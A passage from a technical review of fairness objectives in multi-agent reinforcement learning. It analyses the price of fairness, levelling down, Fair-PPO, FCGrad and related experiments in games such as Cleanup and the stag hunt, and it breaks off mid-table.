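But the machine example had only two jobs and a price of 33%, far above the 6.7% in the table. The reason is that job A could earn up to 36 and job B only 12, so the jobs did not have equal maximums. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* covers this case too. For two players whose maximums L₁ and L₂ are far enough apart, the largest possible price of proportional fairness is

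1 − (L₁ + L₂)/(2L₁),

which for 36 and 12 is exactly one third. The machine example is therefore as bad as proportional fairness can get when one player's maximum is three times the other's. As one player's maximum grows relative to all the others, the formula approaches 50% for two players and 80% for five.

Rescaling the returns so that both maximums equal 1 would make the loss in total return disappear in the machine example. That is reasonable if the numbers only represent each player's preferences. It makes less sense if they are amounts of apples or money, because the total is then a real quantity and rescaling would hide the loss.

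### Levelling down

A game can easily violate convexity, and the loss can then be much larger than these bounds. Suppose two agents can either specialise or do the same job. Specialised roles give one agent a reward of 8 and the other 4, while identical roles give each agent 3. The agents can also take turns in the better role.

| Arrangement | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Total | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
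| Specialised roles | 8 | 4 | 12 | 0.17 |
| Identical roles | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Alternating roles (average) | 6 | 6 | 12 | 0 |

If the agents must earn the same in every episode, they can only take identical roles. The total falls by half, compared with a maximum loss of 11% in the table of bounds. Both agents do worse than with specialised roles, including the one the rule was meant to help. Philosophers call this levelling down, reducing inequality by making some people worse off without making anyone better off.

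If the rule applies to averages over many episodes, the agents can alternate roles, and the total stays at 12. The average return of the agent that would always have had the better role still falls by a quarter, from 8 to 6. This counts as a loss if the agent would have got that role because of its abilities, but not if chance would have assigned the roles before training, because each agent could then expect 6 with or without the rule.

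An inequality penalty can also cause levelling down. With envy weight α, the poorer agent's training objective is 4 − 4α under specialised roles and 3 under identical roles. Once α is above 0.25, the objective favours identical roles, even though the agent earns less in them. A guilt penalty is much less likely to have this effect. With guilt weight β, the richer agent's objective under specialised roles is 8 − 4β, which falls below 3 only if β is above 1.25, and Fehr and Schmidt ruled out weights that high.

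Alternating doesn't solve this if the penalty compares returns within each episode. An agent that takes turns then has an average training utility of 6 − 2α − 2β, which is less than 3 when the weights α and β add up to more than 1.5. Hughes and colleagues used an envy weight of 5, but they applied it to smoothed rewards, so the numbers are not directly comparable.

Fairness-weighted objectives avoid levelling down, which is a danger of methods that target inequality itself. The sum of the agents' log returns and the return of the worst-off agent both increase when every agent's return rises, so these objectives rank specialised roles above identical ones. The pursuit experiments discussed later address how much real teams rely on specialised roles.

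### Fair-PPO in a berry-picking game

La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization*, measured the cost of fairness with trained agents. Their method, Fair-PPO, divides the agents into two groups, one of which has a handicap, and subtracts a penalty from PPO's usual objective:

λ · ( p·|G₁ − G₀| + q·|V₁ − V₀| ).

G₁ and G₀ are the two groups' average returns in the last episode. V₁ and V₀ are the average future returns that PPO predicts for them. p and q (α and β in the paper) weight the past and expected gaps, and λ scales the whole penalty.

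This version aims at demographic parity, meaning equal average returns for the two groups. It does not limit inequality within a group. A second version compares only agents that share some legitimate trait. A third, called counterfactual fairness, compares what an agent earns with and without the handicap.

The main test was Allelopathic Harvest, in which some agents prefer red berries and others blue. Agents can eat berries, ripen them, change a bush's colour or interfere with each other. The more bushes there are of one colour, the faster that colour spreads. As a handicap, half the agents in each group can move only every second turn. La Malfa and colleagues tried 25 combinations of p and q, including plain PPO, where both are zero.

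Agents generally earned less under policies with a smaller gap between fast and slow agents. Under the most equal policies, agents spent much of their time ripening berries, which mostly helps others, while under the most unequal ones they spent more time eating. An earlier version of the paper (La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists results for the four fairest settings of each kind of penalty. In those settings, with the first two kinds of penalty, fast agents earned 45% to 57% less than under plain PPO, and slow agents earned 44% to 55% less.

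This looks a lot like levelling down. The penalty reduced the gap between the groups by up to 50% to 60%, but a gap measured in points shrinks whenever both groups lose a similar share of their earnings. In the fairest setting, fast agents lost 56% and slow agents lost 53%. If they had earned 100 and 60 points under plain PPO, those losses would leave them with 44 and 28. The gap would fall from 40 points to 16, a 60% reduction, but the slow agents would still earn only 64% as much as the fast ones, up from 60%.

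The price-of-fairness calculation suggests that much of the loss was avoidable. Suppose that, with everyone working for its benefit, the slow group could earn at least half as much as the fast group could. If the agents can also mix joint policies and no returns are negative, then the cost of making the two groups exactly equal is at most

1 − 2r/(r + ½)²,

where r is the ratio of the two groups' maximums. (At r = 1, this is the 11.1% in the table above.) At r = 2 it is 36%. Plain PPO earns no more than the best attainable total, so a perfect fair policy would cost at most 36% relative to PPO too. Fair-PPO lost more than that without even achieving full equality, so on these assumptions it missed fair policies that would have paid better.

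The form of the penalty may be part of the reason. The groups' past returns are fixed numbers by the time PPO updates a policy, so if the formula is taken literally, subtracting them does not change the direction of the update. The penalty's other term can shrink when the predictions change, even if behaviour stays the same. La Malfa and colleagues found no clear trend as either weight varied, and one of the weakest penalties (p = 0, q = 0.25) produced the smallest gap under demographic parity.

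They also use "price of fairness" in a different sense from Bertsimas and colleagues. Their baseline is whatever policy PPO learned, so the price can be negative. It was negative in two of the counterfactual settings, where fast agents gained 5% and slow agents 18% in one, and 1% and 5% in the other. These settings left disparity at 0.41 and 0.44, much higher than the 0.25 and 0.28 in the two fairest settings, where agents lost between 33% and 42%.

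### Fair-PPO in a simulated hospital

The 2026 paper adds a second test, HospitalSim, in which 300 patients arrive each day. One agent sends them to wards, another assigns nurses and robots to escort patients who have trouble moving, and a third moves doctors between wards. Fairness here means treating patients equally whether or not they have trouble moving. The patients do not learn, so the results describe the hospital's output rather than the agents' own returns.

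La Malfa and colleagues compare Fair-PPO with two older fairness methods. In FEN, a controller switches between an efficient policy and several fairer ones. In SOTO, each agent has a selfish policy and a team-oriented one trained on a fairness-weighted objective.

| Method | Patients treated per day | Gap between patient groups |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 105.9 | 6.83 |
| Fair-PPO (p = 0.25, q = 0.5) | 105.8 | 6.62 |
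| Fair-PPO (p = 0.5, q = 0.25) | 68.7 | 5.31 |
| FEN | 223.2 | 11.76 |
| SOTO | 240.0 | 9.10 |

The fairest setting treats 35% fewer patients than plain PPO and reduces the gap by 22%. The milder setting treats almost as many patients as plain PPO but barely reduces the gap. A third setting, with both weights at 0.25, makes the gap slightly larger.

The 35% figure is less reliable than it looks. La Malfa and colleagues also report the gap separately for patients with high, medium and low priority. There, plain PPO treated 63.9 patients a day, and three fair versions treated between 63.8 and 64.2. Plain PPO's output therefore differs by 40% between the two sets of results, more than the loss attributed to fairness. Perhaps training ends up at either about 65 or about 106 patients a day for reasons unrelated to fairness, and the fairest setting happened to land at the lower level.

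SOTO treated more than twice as many patients as plain PPO, so PPO was far below the best attainable total. SOTO's structure also differs from PPO's in other ways, so the gain may not come from its team-oriented objective. In the berry game, by contrast, FEN had the smallest gap between fast and slow agents, but its agents ate the berries until few were left and earned far less than the other methods' agents.

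### An equity constraint that keeps the total

Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Welfare*, report that equity need not reduce aggregate returns. They object that measures such as the Gini coefficient do not show which agents are far from the average. In their method, small differences are acceptable and only agents outside a tolerance band count. If agent i earns xᵢ, the average is x̄ and the tolerance is τ, the agent's excess is

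eᵢ = max(|xᵢ − x̄| − τx̄, 0).

They then calculate how much excess would have to move between agents for everyone to have the same amount:

H = ½ Σᵢ |eᵢ − ē|,

where ē is the average excess. Training maximises return while keeping the expected value of H, divided by the number of agents, below a chosen limit. A multiplier controls the strength of the penalty. It rises while H is over the limit and falls back towards zero otherwise, so agents that already meet the limit train normally.

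This measure has a serious flaw: it is zero whenever all agents are equally far from the average, however far that is. If four agents earn 2, 2, 0 and 0, each is 1 away from the average, so H is 0 although two of them have nothing. With only two agents, H is always 0. One of the paper's proofs counts only earnings above the average, which would avoid the problem. It is safer to judge the method by what the agents earned.

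Nguyen and colleagues added their constraint to several existing algorithms and tested them in two games. In the Matthew Effect, ten agents collect items and become larger and faster with each one, so an early lead tends to grow. With the constraint, returns in this game stayed about the same or improved, and the worst-off agent earned more. In Job Scheduling, four agents share one server on a five-by-five grid. The table shows the share of time the server was in use and the shares that the worst-off and best-off agents got, first without the constraint and then with it. The figures are averages over 100 runs. COMA and WQMIX are standard algorithms for cooperative teams.

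| Algorithm | Server in use | Worst-off agent | Best-off agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMA | 0.98 → 0.95 | 0.00 → 0.03 | 0.83 → 0.61 |
| FEN | 0.93 → 0.94 | 0.03 → 0.05 | 0.62 → 0.52 |
| WQMIX | 0.35 → 0.78 | 0.06 → 0.03 | 0.11 → 0.51 |

With COMA, the total barely changed, but the best-off agent lost about a quarter of its share. Of the 0.22 it lost, 0.16 went to the two middle agents together and 0.03 to the worst-off agent, and 0.03 went unused. This is similar to the alternating roles above, where the group keeps its total and the favoured agent gets less. SOTO followed the same pattern, with the server still in use 99% of the time. The best-off agent's share fell to 0.85, from between 0.93 and 0.98 depending on the version, while the worst-off agent still got almost nothing.

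It makes sense that sharing did not greatly reduce the total in this game. An hour of server time counts the same whichever agent uses it, so sharing loses only the time agents take to change places. In the machine example, by contrast, each hour given to job B earned a third of what it would have earned with job A.

WQMIX is the exception. With the constraint, its agents used the server more than twice as much but shared it far less equally, and the worst-off agent's share fell by half. Without the constraint, inequality was already close to zero because none of the agents got much done, so the constraint should have had little to correct. The increase in use probably came from some other effect of the changed training, and it would be wrong to count it as a benefit of equity.

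### Two baselines for fair navigation

An older experiment shows that a method can look efficient or wasteful depending on the baseline. In *Cooperation and Fairness in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Aloor, Nayak and colleagues (2024) trained groups of agents to cover a set of goals, with one agent at each. They measured efficiency by the total distance the agents travelled, and fairness by the average distance per agent divided by the standard deviation of those distances.

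During training, a central program assigned the goals and rewarded each agent for approaching its own. One version assigned goals at random. An efficiency-first version assigned them to minimise the total distance travelled, and the fair version assigned them to minimise the longest distance any agent had to travel. The fair version also rewarded agents for keeping their distances similar. In the tests, the agents chose their own goals based on what they could see nearby.

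On average, the fair agents travelled 14% less than those trained with random goals and 7% more than the efficiency-first agents. Random assignment is a weak baseline because it ignores distance, and between 12% and 21% of its agents never reached a goal of their own. The efficiency-first version is closer to the total-reward baseline, and by that standard fairness reduced performance.

The 7% average also hides a trend. Aloor and colleagues trained all the agents in groups of three, then tested them in groups of up to ten in the same space. The table gives the median total distance over 100 episodes.

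| Agents | Random goals | Efficiency-first | Fair | Fair compared with efficiency-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.42 | 4.08 | 4.04 | −1% |
| 5 | 6.67 | 5.47 | 5.60 | +2% |
| 7 | 9.42 | 7.40 | 8.12 | +10% |
| 10 | 13.79 | 10.04 | 11.68 | +16% |

Fairness did not increase the distance travelled with three agents, but it increased it by 16% with ten. The pattern was similar when the agents had to form a circle, where three fair agents travelled 16% less than efficiency-first ones and ten travelled 20% more.

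If we measure time instead of distance, the fair agents did slightly better than the efficiency-first agents in all four group sizes. With seven agents, for example, they finished after 53% of the episode instead of 59%. The task ends only when the last agent arrives, and shortening the longest trip helps that agent most. A delivery company that pays for fuel would prefer the efficiency-first version, but a rescue team might well prefer the fair one because it finishes sooner.

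Part of the extra distance agents travelled in crowded spaces was wasted. Aloor and colleagues found that agents sometimes loitered around the goals because the added movement made their distances more equal. If one agent has travelled 2 units and another 4, the first can raise the fairness reward by wandering for 2 more, even though this doesn't help any agent arrive sooner.

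## Whether fairness helps agents explore and learn

Agents can reach a higher total reward when trained on a fair objective than when trained on the total itself. In the Cleanup experiment mentioned earlier, agents trained on proportional fairness picked about three times as many apples as agents trained on total reward. A fair objective cannot raise the best attainable total, so the agents trained on fairness must have been better at finding good behaviour. One explanation is that a shared total gives each agent a poor signal to learn from, and a fair objective improves the signal for agents that have fallen behind.

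### The lazy agent problem

Under total-reward training, every agent receives the sum of what all the agents earned. An agent that wanders while a teammate eats an apple gets the same reward as the teammate. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) calls this a spurious reward, because it comes from behaviour the agent may not see. The problem gets worse in larger groups, where most of the reward has nothing to do with any one agent's actions. Teammates also try new actions as they learn, and an agent cannot easily distinguish the effects of those actions from chance.

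Agents trained on a shared reward sometimes stop contributing. When Sunehag and colleagues had one central program control two agents, it often learned a useful policy for one and left the other inactive, because the second agent's exploration interfered with the first and lowered the team's reward. They compare this to a two-player soccer team that trains on the number of goals it scores. If one player becomes the better scorer, shots by the weaker player make the team do worse on average, so the weaker player learns to stop shooting and never improves. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) uses the term "lazy agent problem" more broadly, for agents that become complacent because they cannot work out their own contribution to a shared reward.

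There are ways to fix this that have nothing to do with fairness. Sunehag and colleagues trained a network to split the team's expected return into a sum of parts, one per agent:

Q(h, a) ≈ Σᵢ Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ).

Here hᵢ is what agent i has observed so far and aᵢ is its action. Only the sum has to match the team's reward, but each part depends on one agent's observations and actions, so the agent can use its own part to choose actions. In a range of two-player maze tasks, this worked much better than central control or training each agent separately on the joint reward. Sharing one network between the agents also helped, because it kept them from ending up with one skilled policy and one idle one.

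In *Discovering Causality for Efficient Cooperation in Multi-Agent Environments*, Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2023) estimated whether each agent's observations had a causal relationship with the team's reward, and used the estimates to detect and penalise lazy agents. This improved both the team's performance and the agents' individual abilities. Any claim that fairness helps agents learn therefore has to be weighed against simpler remedies such as this one.

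### How a fair objective changes the signal

Many learning algorithms adjust a policy using the advantage of each action, which is how much more an agent can expect to earn after that action than it would on average from the same state. Total-reward training adds up the advantages of all the agents and makes actions with a high sum more likely. In their February 2026 paper, Xu and colleagues replace this sum with a fair advantage:

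Aᶠ = Σⱼ cⱼ · Aⱼ(s, a) / Vⱼ(s₀).

Aⱼ is agent j's advantage, and Vⱼ(s₀) is its expected return from the start of the episode. The weight cⱼ is 1 for the agent being trained and the altruism weight w for every other agent. Aⱼ is divided by Vⱼ(s₀) because proportional fairness maximises the sum of log Vⱼ, and the derivative of log V is 1/V.

Suppose one agent expects a return of 20 and another expects 2. The poorer agent tries to harvest, which raises its own return by 1 but lowers the richer agent's by 3 because they get in each other's way. Total-reward training treats this as a net loss of 2 and discourages it. With w = 1, the fair advantage is 1/2 − 3/20 = 0.35, so training encourages the poorer agent to keep trying. The soccer example has the same structure but the opposite result.

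The division also reduces noise for the poorer agent. A chance variation of 5 points in the richer agent's return is five times as large as the 1-point gain from harvesting. After the division, the variation is 0.25 and the gain is 0.5, so the gain is twice as large.

But the richer agent's signal gets worse, because a 1-point improvement in its own return counts for only 0.05, while a 1-point fluctuation in the poorer agent's return counts for 0.5. If all agents expect the same return, the division scales every advantage equally, so the fair signal points in the same direction as the total-reward signal. A fair objective therefore doesn't improve credit assignment at the start of training, when no agent has learned to harvest, but it starts to help once some agents have pulled ahead.

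### Seven agents in Cleanup

Xu and colleagues tested this with seven agents in Cleanup, each with its own networks and an 11-by-11 view. The agents started at random positions and episodes lasted only 100 steps, so an agent that started near the apples had a large head start. They compared MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO, with Fair MAPPO, which replaces the usual advantage with the fair advantage. The main comparison used full altruism (w = 1), so all seven agents had the same objective under both algorithms.

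Under total reward, the harvest levelled off near 40 apples per episode. Two agents learned to harvest, while the others cleaned the river or did nothing, and the Gini coefficient was close to 0.8. Under proportional fairness, the harvest kept rising and reached about 120 apples per episode by the end of training.

This is strong evidence that the total-reward agents had not found their own optimum. The fair agents harvested about 120, so the best attainable total was at least that high, and total-reward training reached no more than a third of it. Fairness helped the agents search but did not raise the best attainable total. Xu and colleagues note that seven agents could not pick enough apples to put real pressure on the supply, so a large part of the shortfall probably came from agents that never learned to harvest.

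However, the baseline was weak. Xu and colleagues gave each agent its own network so that different strategies could emerge, but this removed a known protection against lazy agents. Training was also short, at 300,000 steps, or 3,000 episodes if that figure includes all ten parallel copies of the game. The Cleanup agents in *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* collected more experience than that in five rounds of updates, at 64,000 steps per round. Total-reward training may just have needed longer, although its harvest had stopped rising. The published curves are moving averages, so they don't show how often a newly trained group would get stuck at 40.

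### Who gained in Cleanup

By the earlier estimate, each fair agent collected about 17 apples and the best harvester among the total-reward agents collected at least 20. Judging by the Gini coefficient, that harvester probably collected considerably more. An equal split between two of seven agents would give a coefficient of only 0.71. A coefficient of 0.8 requires one agent to have at least 80% of the apples, so the best harvester would have at least 32 and the next no more than 8.

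On these estimates, the best harvester lost almost half its apples under fair training, the second-best roughly doubled its harvest, and the other five went from almost nothing to about 17 each. The figures are rough because they come from rounded totals. But even if the Gini coefficient was 0.75, for example, the best harvester had at least 25 apples under total-reward training, still well above 17. Fair training was therefore probably not a Pareto improvement over total-reward training.

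As in the earlier example of specialised roles, this loss matters less if chance decides who gets the best role. Before training, each agent could expect about 6 apples if the group trained for total reward and 17 if it trained for proportional fairness, so fair training would have been the better choice for every agent at that point. But the experiment compares two shared objectives, so it does not show that each agent would also gain over selfish training.

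### Less altruism worked better

Xu and colleagues then varied the altruism weight, w. With Fair MAPPO, w = 0.7 gave the largest harvest. A weight of 0.2 did less well, apparently because the agents gave the others too little weight to coordinate the cleaning. Full altruism, the setting in the main comparison, gave the worst harvest and the worst Gini coefficient. With Fair MAA2C, a less stable algorithm, w = 0.5 did best, but the harvest dropped sharply several times during training, so that result is hard to interpret.

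Credit assignment can explain why full altruism did worst. When seven agents have equal returns, an agent's own advantage makes up 14% of the weight in its signal at w = 1, 19% at w = 0.7, and 45% at w = 0.2. Xu and colleagues similarly say that full altruism has this problem under both the total-reward and fair objectives, but that it is milder under the fair one.

A fair objective also requires less altruism to make cooperation stable. In a two-player dilemma where mutual cooperation pays R, defecting against a cooperator pays T, and cooperating against a defector pays S, they show that mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium once

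w ≥ (log T − log R) / (log R − log S).

In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, with 1 added to every payoff so that the logarithms are defined, the threshold weight is 0.29, compared with 0.67 for plain altruism without logarithms. Agents with a fair objective can therefore give more weight to their own signal and still have reason to cooperate.

But if agents learn better when they give less weight to other agents' rewards, they may not need fairness at all. The half-weight scheme of Guo and colleagues supports this. It gives agents a clearer individual signal without a fairness term or any adjustment for who is ahead, and agents trained with it earned almost twice as much in Cleanup as agents trained on total reward. That gain isn't directly comparable with the threefold gain from Fair MAPPO because the experiments used different settings.

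### Stronger baselines

In the June 2026 follow-up, Xu and colleagues compared fair objectives with two stronger total-reward algorithms, HATRPO and HAPPO. Both update the agents one at a time in random order, and each update accounts for the changes earlier agents have just made. In an idealised version of the method, the shared objective never falls and training approaches a Nash equilibrium, although that equilibrium may be far from the best outcome.

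In Harvest, the fair versions did slightly better than the total-reward versions and had lower Gini coefficients. Under all the methods, agents learned to keep some apples growing until the end of the 500-step episode. In Cleanup, the fair versions had a minimal advantage in apples. The different groups also did about the same amount of cleaning, around 200 actions per episode, so fairness was no longer making idle agents active.

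A better learning algorithm seems to remove most of the benefit of fairness, but we can't tell how much of the difference came from the algorithm and how much from the episodes, which were five times as long as in the February experiment. Fair MAPPO seemed to do better in Cleanup than the new fair methods, despite having no theoretical guarantee, so a fair method still had the best result. But the comparison did not include MAPPO trained on total reward, so we can't tell whether fairness contributed to that result.

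The June paper also shows a danger in helping the worst-off agent too much. It generalises the fair advantage by dividing each agent's advantage by (0.1 + Vⱼ)^κ, where Vⱼ is the agent's expected return, κ is the fairness exponent and the 0.1 prevents division by zero. If one agent's expected return is 10 and another's is 0, their advantages are divided by 10.1^κ and 0.1^κ respectively.

| Fairness exponent κ | Weight on the poorer agent, relative to the richer one |
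|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 10 |
| 1 | 101 |
| 1.5 | about 1,000 |

Xu and colleagues found that performance dropped and training became unstable when κ was above 1. They attribute this to the "worst learners", which dominate the objective. If these agents fail to explore, everyone's updates depend on a signal with little useful information. Smaller updates helped to some extent. For HATRPO in Cleanup, the version with κ = 1.5 used a limit on policy changes ten times stricter than the other versions.

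This complicates the February paper's explanation that a fair objective encourages agents to explore whenever an imbalance appears. If that always happened, the worst learners would not stay stuck. A higher weight gives an agent's successes more influence, but it cannot produce the first success.

### Resolving conflicts between two objectives

*Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* keeps each agent's own return and the group's average return as separate objectives. Its method, FCGrad, calculates a gradient for each objective, which is the direction of policy change that raises that return fastest. If the inner product of the two gradients is zero or positive, the objectives do not conflict, and the agent follows a weighted average of the gradients.

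If the inner product is negative, improving one return would lower the other. FCGrad then favours whichever return is lower. For an agent that earns less than the average, the update is

g = g_own − (g_own · g_group / ‖g_group‖²) · g_group.

This removes the part of g_own that would reduce the group's return. With g_own = (2, 1) and g_group = (−1, 1), for example, the update is (1.5, 1.5), which improves the agent's own return and leaves the average unchanged for a small enough step. An agent that earns more than the average instead follows the group's gradient, without the part that would reduce its own return.

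The paper proves that an agent's update lowers neither its own return nor the average return if the steps are small enough, and that the gap between the two eventually closes if conflicts keep occurring. It acknowledges that conflicts may not keep occurring in practice. The first result also does not protect any other particular agent's return. When all agents update together, one can gain at another's expense while the average stays the same.

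Four agents played Cleanup and Harvest, with two always starting near the apples. Over four random seeds in Cleanup, FCGrad matched total-reward training on average return and raised the lowest individual return. In Harvest, both the lowest and the average return were higher with FCGrad, so the total-reward agents had again fallen short of the highest total reward they could have reached.

As in the experiment with seven agents, not every agent gained in Cleanup. When the agents were trained on total reward, one took most of the apples while another mainly cleaned. The Gini coefficients imply that the richest agent received at least 62% of the combined return under this training and at most 47% under FCGrad. Because the combined return was about the same in both cases, the richest agent's return must have fallen by roughly a quarter or more.

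One version had no conflict rule and followed the weighted average of the two gradients at every step. Its results help separate the effects. The table shows the Gini coefficients.

| Game | Total reward | Weighted average only | FCGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanup | 0.558 | 0.266 | 0.223 |
| Harvest | 0.182 | 0.146 | 0.093 |
| Unfair Coins | 0.474 | 0.048 | 0.010 |

In Cleanup, almost 90% of the reduction in inequality came from adding each agent's own return to its objective. The rest came from the conflict rule, the only part of the method that depends on which agents are ahead. In Harvest, the conflict rule accounted for about 60% of the reduction.

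Unfair Coins is a useful contrast because the best policy is easy to learn. Fifteen of every sixteen coins are green, and the total return is highest when each agent collects only coins of its own colour. Agents trained on total reward learned to do this, so fairness could add little. If the pair collects every coin, the agent that owns the red coins has to take about 23% of the green ones to make the returns equal. For every sixteen coins, the agents' returns then go from 15 and 1 to 4.5 each, and the total falls by 44%.

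### Earlier evidence from FEN and SOTO

Two older methods show that a fair objective can be hard to learn from in its own right. Jiang and Lu (2019), in *Learning Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems*, introduced FEN, the method with a controller that switches between policies. The controller's reward rises with the group's average earnings ū and falls as the agent's own earnings uᵢ move away from that average in either direction:

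(ū/c) / (ε + |uᵢ/ū − 1|).

Here c is the largest reward available in one step, and ε is a small constant. One of the controller's policies maximises the agent's own reward, while the other policies learn varied behaviour that the controller can use to let other agents catch up.

Jiang and Lu also trained agents directly on this reward, without the controller. The table shows results for the ten agents in the Matthew Effect game, where an early lead tends to grow.

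| Training | Total | Poorest agent | Richest agent | Episodes until learning settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 791 | 1 | 202 | 100 |
| Average reward of the group | 527 | 2 | 126 | 1,000 |
| Fairness reward without controller | 251 | 23 | 26 | 6,000 |
| FEN | 830 | 79 | 94 | 300 |

Training on the group's average reward, which has the same optimum as total reward, gave a much lower total than selfish training. Jiang and Lu attribute similar results in another game to the difficulty individual agents have optimising an average that depends on everyone. Using the fairness reward alone gave an even lower total, and learning took six times as long. FEN's success therefore depended on a separate policy that could learn from the agent's own reward. Its small lead over selfish training is uncertain because the totals varied so much over five runs. Its richest agent earned less than half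 as much as the richest agent under selfish training.

Zimmer, Glanois and colleagues (2021) reached a similar conclusion with SOTO in *Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Their method divided each agent's signal by its return raised to the power κ, five years before Xu and colleagues used the same weighting. They point out that an agent cannot learn from this weighting whether a good result came from its own actions or another agent's.

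Zimmer and colleagues had agents learn selfishly first. At the start of training, each agent always follows its selfish policy. The probability of doing so falls steadily to zero halfway through training, as a team-oriented policy takes over. That policy uses the selfish policy's suggestions as an input. In the Matthew Effect environment, this method produced a higher total return and more equality than training directly on the same fair objective. Performance fell when the selfish policy was replaced with an untrained one, so the agents were using what they had learned on their own.

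### What would test the exploration explanation

Xu and colleagues suggest that exploration explains their Cleanup result but do not test this. They measure how many apples the agents pick and how evenly they pick them, and these measurements cannot distinguish between more exploration, a clearer signal and a baseline that needed longer training. The evidence from partial altruism, FEN and SOTO favours the clearer signal, because agents in those experiments learned better when more of their training depended on their own rewards.

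A direct test would repeat the seven-agent experiment with an extra group, in which training would calculate the fair weights 1/Vⱼ as usual but shuffle them among the agents at each update. The weights would be as large and varied as before, but would no longer favour the agents that were behind. If this group also picked 120 apples, the benefit would have nothing to do with fairness. If it stayed near 40, the benefit would come from helping the agents that had fallen behind. Recording how often each idle agent entered the orchard would show whether those agents explored more or only learned more from the same visits. A further group with plain partial altruism, at w = 0.7 and without logarithms, would show whether a clearer individual signal is enough.

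Another useful experiment would switch the fair agents to total reward once they had learned to harvest. If they still picked 120 apples or more, total-reward training would have lacked only a good starting point. Developers who care only about the total could then use a fair objective early in training and drop it later.

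## Whether fairness helps an agent escape coordination traps

The agents in the previous section missed high returns because they failed to learn good behaviour. But agents can also get stuck after each has learned its best response to the others. This happens in a coordination trap, a stable outcome (a Nash equilibrium) that is worse for every agent than another stable outcome of the same game.

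In the stag hunt from the first section, the trap is that both agents hunt hare and each gets 3, instead of the 4 each would get if both hunted stag. *Jump-starting coordination in a stag hunt* (Avramopoulos, 2016) calls selecting the worse equilibrium a coordination failure, and gives the adoption of technical standards as one real case. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma is not a trap in this sense, because mutual cooperation is not stable for selfish agents.

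Simple learning algorithms often end up in the trap. In *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), agents trained with policy gradient, which makes actions more likely the more reward they bring, settled on hare from most starting points. Agents trained with LOLA, a method that takes into account how the partner's learning will respond, usually reached stag. LOLA agents are still selfish, so escaping the trap doesn't always require fairness or altruism. But in a game where aggression is rewarded only against a peaceful partner, LOLA agents chose aggression 70% of the time and earned less than ordinary learners.

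### Altruism, guilt and envy

A selfish agent hunts stag only if it expects its partner to hunt stag with probability above 3/4. A lower threshold makes the trap easier to escape, so we can compare social preferences by how they change the threshold.

Let p be the probability that the partner hunts stag. An agent that values its partner's payoff as much as its own expects 8p + 3(1 − p) from stag and 3p + 6(1 − p) from hare. Stag is better once p exceeds 3/8, half the threshold for a selfish agent.

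With an inequality penalty, stag is worth 4p − 3α(1 − p) and hare is worth 3 − 3βp, where α is the envy weight and β the guilt weight. The threshold becomes

(3 + 3α) / (4 + 3α + 3β).

A guilt weight of 0.5 alone lowers it to about 0.55, an envy weight of 1 alone raises it to about 0.86, and the two together put it at 0.71. Whenever the envy weight is more than three times the guilt weight, the agent is harder to get out of the trap than a selfish one.

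Rearranging the penalty explains the difference. When an agent is ahead of its partner, its utility is (1 − β) times its own payoff plus β times its partner's, so guilt is a form of altruism that applies only to the richer agent. When it is behind, its utility is (1 + α) times its own payoff minus α times its partner's, so envy is a form of spite. In the stag hunt, an agent falls behind only by hunting stag alone. Fear of that outcome keeps selfish agents hunting hare, and envy makes the outcome worse. Envy helped in Harvest because envious agents fined the others for overpicking, but the stag hunt has no fines.

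Fairness-weighted objectives are much closer to altruism, because they always count a gain to the partner as good. If the agent must choose one animal or the other, the threshold is 0.375 for total reward, 0.40 for proportional fairness and 0.43 for helping only the worst-off agent. All three make the trap much easier to escape, although putting more weight on fairness slightly weakens the effect.

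Experiments with people also suggest that altruism and fairness can favor opposite choices. Gueye, Quérou and Soubeyran (2020), in *Social Preferences and Coordination*, had 90 groups of three play a game in which each player could stay out and keep 60 points or join a project. If all three joined, they earned 62, 61 and 60 in the more equal version and 111, 87 and 60 in the unequal one. The third player gained nothing by joining in either version, and would drop to 10 by joining alone. In the first ten rounds, all three joined 28.5% of the time in the unequal version and 11.4% of the time in the more equal one. Even the third player joined about twice as often in the unequal version (37% against 19%). A dislike of inequality should have had the opposite effect, so concern for the total payoff seems to have mattered more.

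Chmura, Kube and colleagues found the reverse with two players, who could coordinate on equal payoffs or on unequal payoffs that were better for both. The larger the inequality, the less often they reached the better outcome. The best explanation was that players believed their partners disliked inequality, whether or not they disliked it themselves. An agent could therefore stay in a trap just because it suspects that others dislike inequality. Gueye and colleagues consider this result hard to interpret because the study compares different people across seven versions of the game, with about 20 pairs in each.

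### Making one agent prosocial

If an agent's partner is also learning, the agent can influence what the partner learns. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, asked whether a developer who controls only one agent, and cares only about that agent's reward, should still train it partly on its partner's reward. They proved that doing so can increase the agent's own reward in games with the following form.

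| | Partner hunts | Partner forages |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt | h, h | g, c |
| Forage | c, g | m, m |

The theorem requires h > c ≥ m > g. In other words, hunting together is best, and foraging is safe, while hunting alone is the worst outcome. A prosocial agent trains on (1 − v) times its own reward plus v times its partner's, so v = 0 is selfish and v = 0.5 gives the two rewards equal weight. The agent prefers to hunt when the probability that its partner hunts is above

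p* = [(m − g) − v(c − g)] / (h + m − g − c).

This threshold falls as v rises. In the model, each agent holds a belief about how likely its partner is to hunt, chooses the best response, and adjusts the belief after seeing the partner's choice. If both beliefs start above the agents' thresholds, both agents hunt and become more confident. If both start below, both forage. If only one agent hunts at first, its belief falls while its partner's rises, and the result depends on which belief crosses its threshold first.

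A simple version of our stag hunt shows how much one agent can achieve. Suppose both beliefs move by the same small step after each round. The pair then ends up on stag whenever the sum of the starting beliefs exceeds the sum of the thresholds. If each starting belief is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the chances of reaching stag are as follows.

| Preference | Threshold | One agent has it, partner is selfish | Both agents have it |
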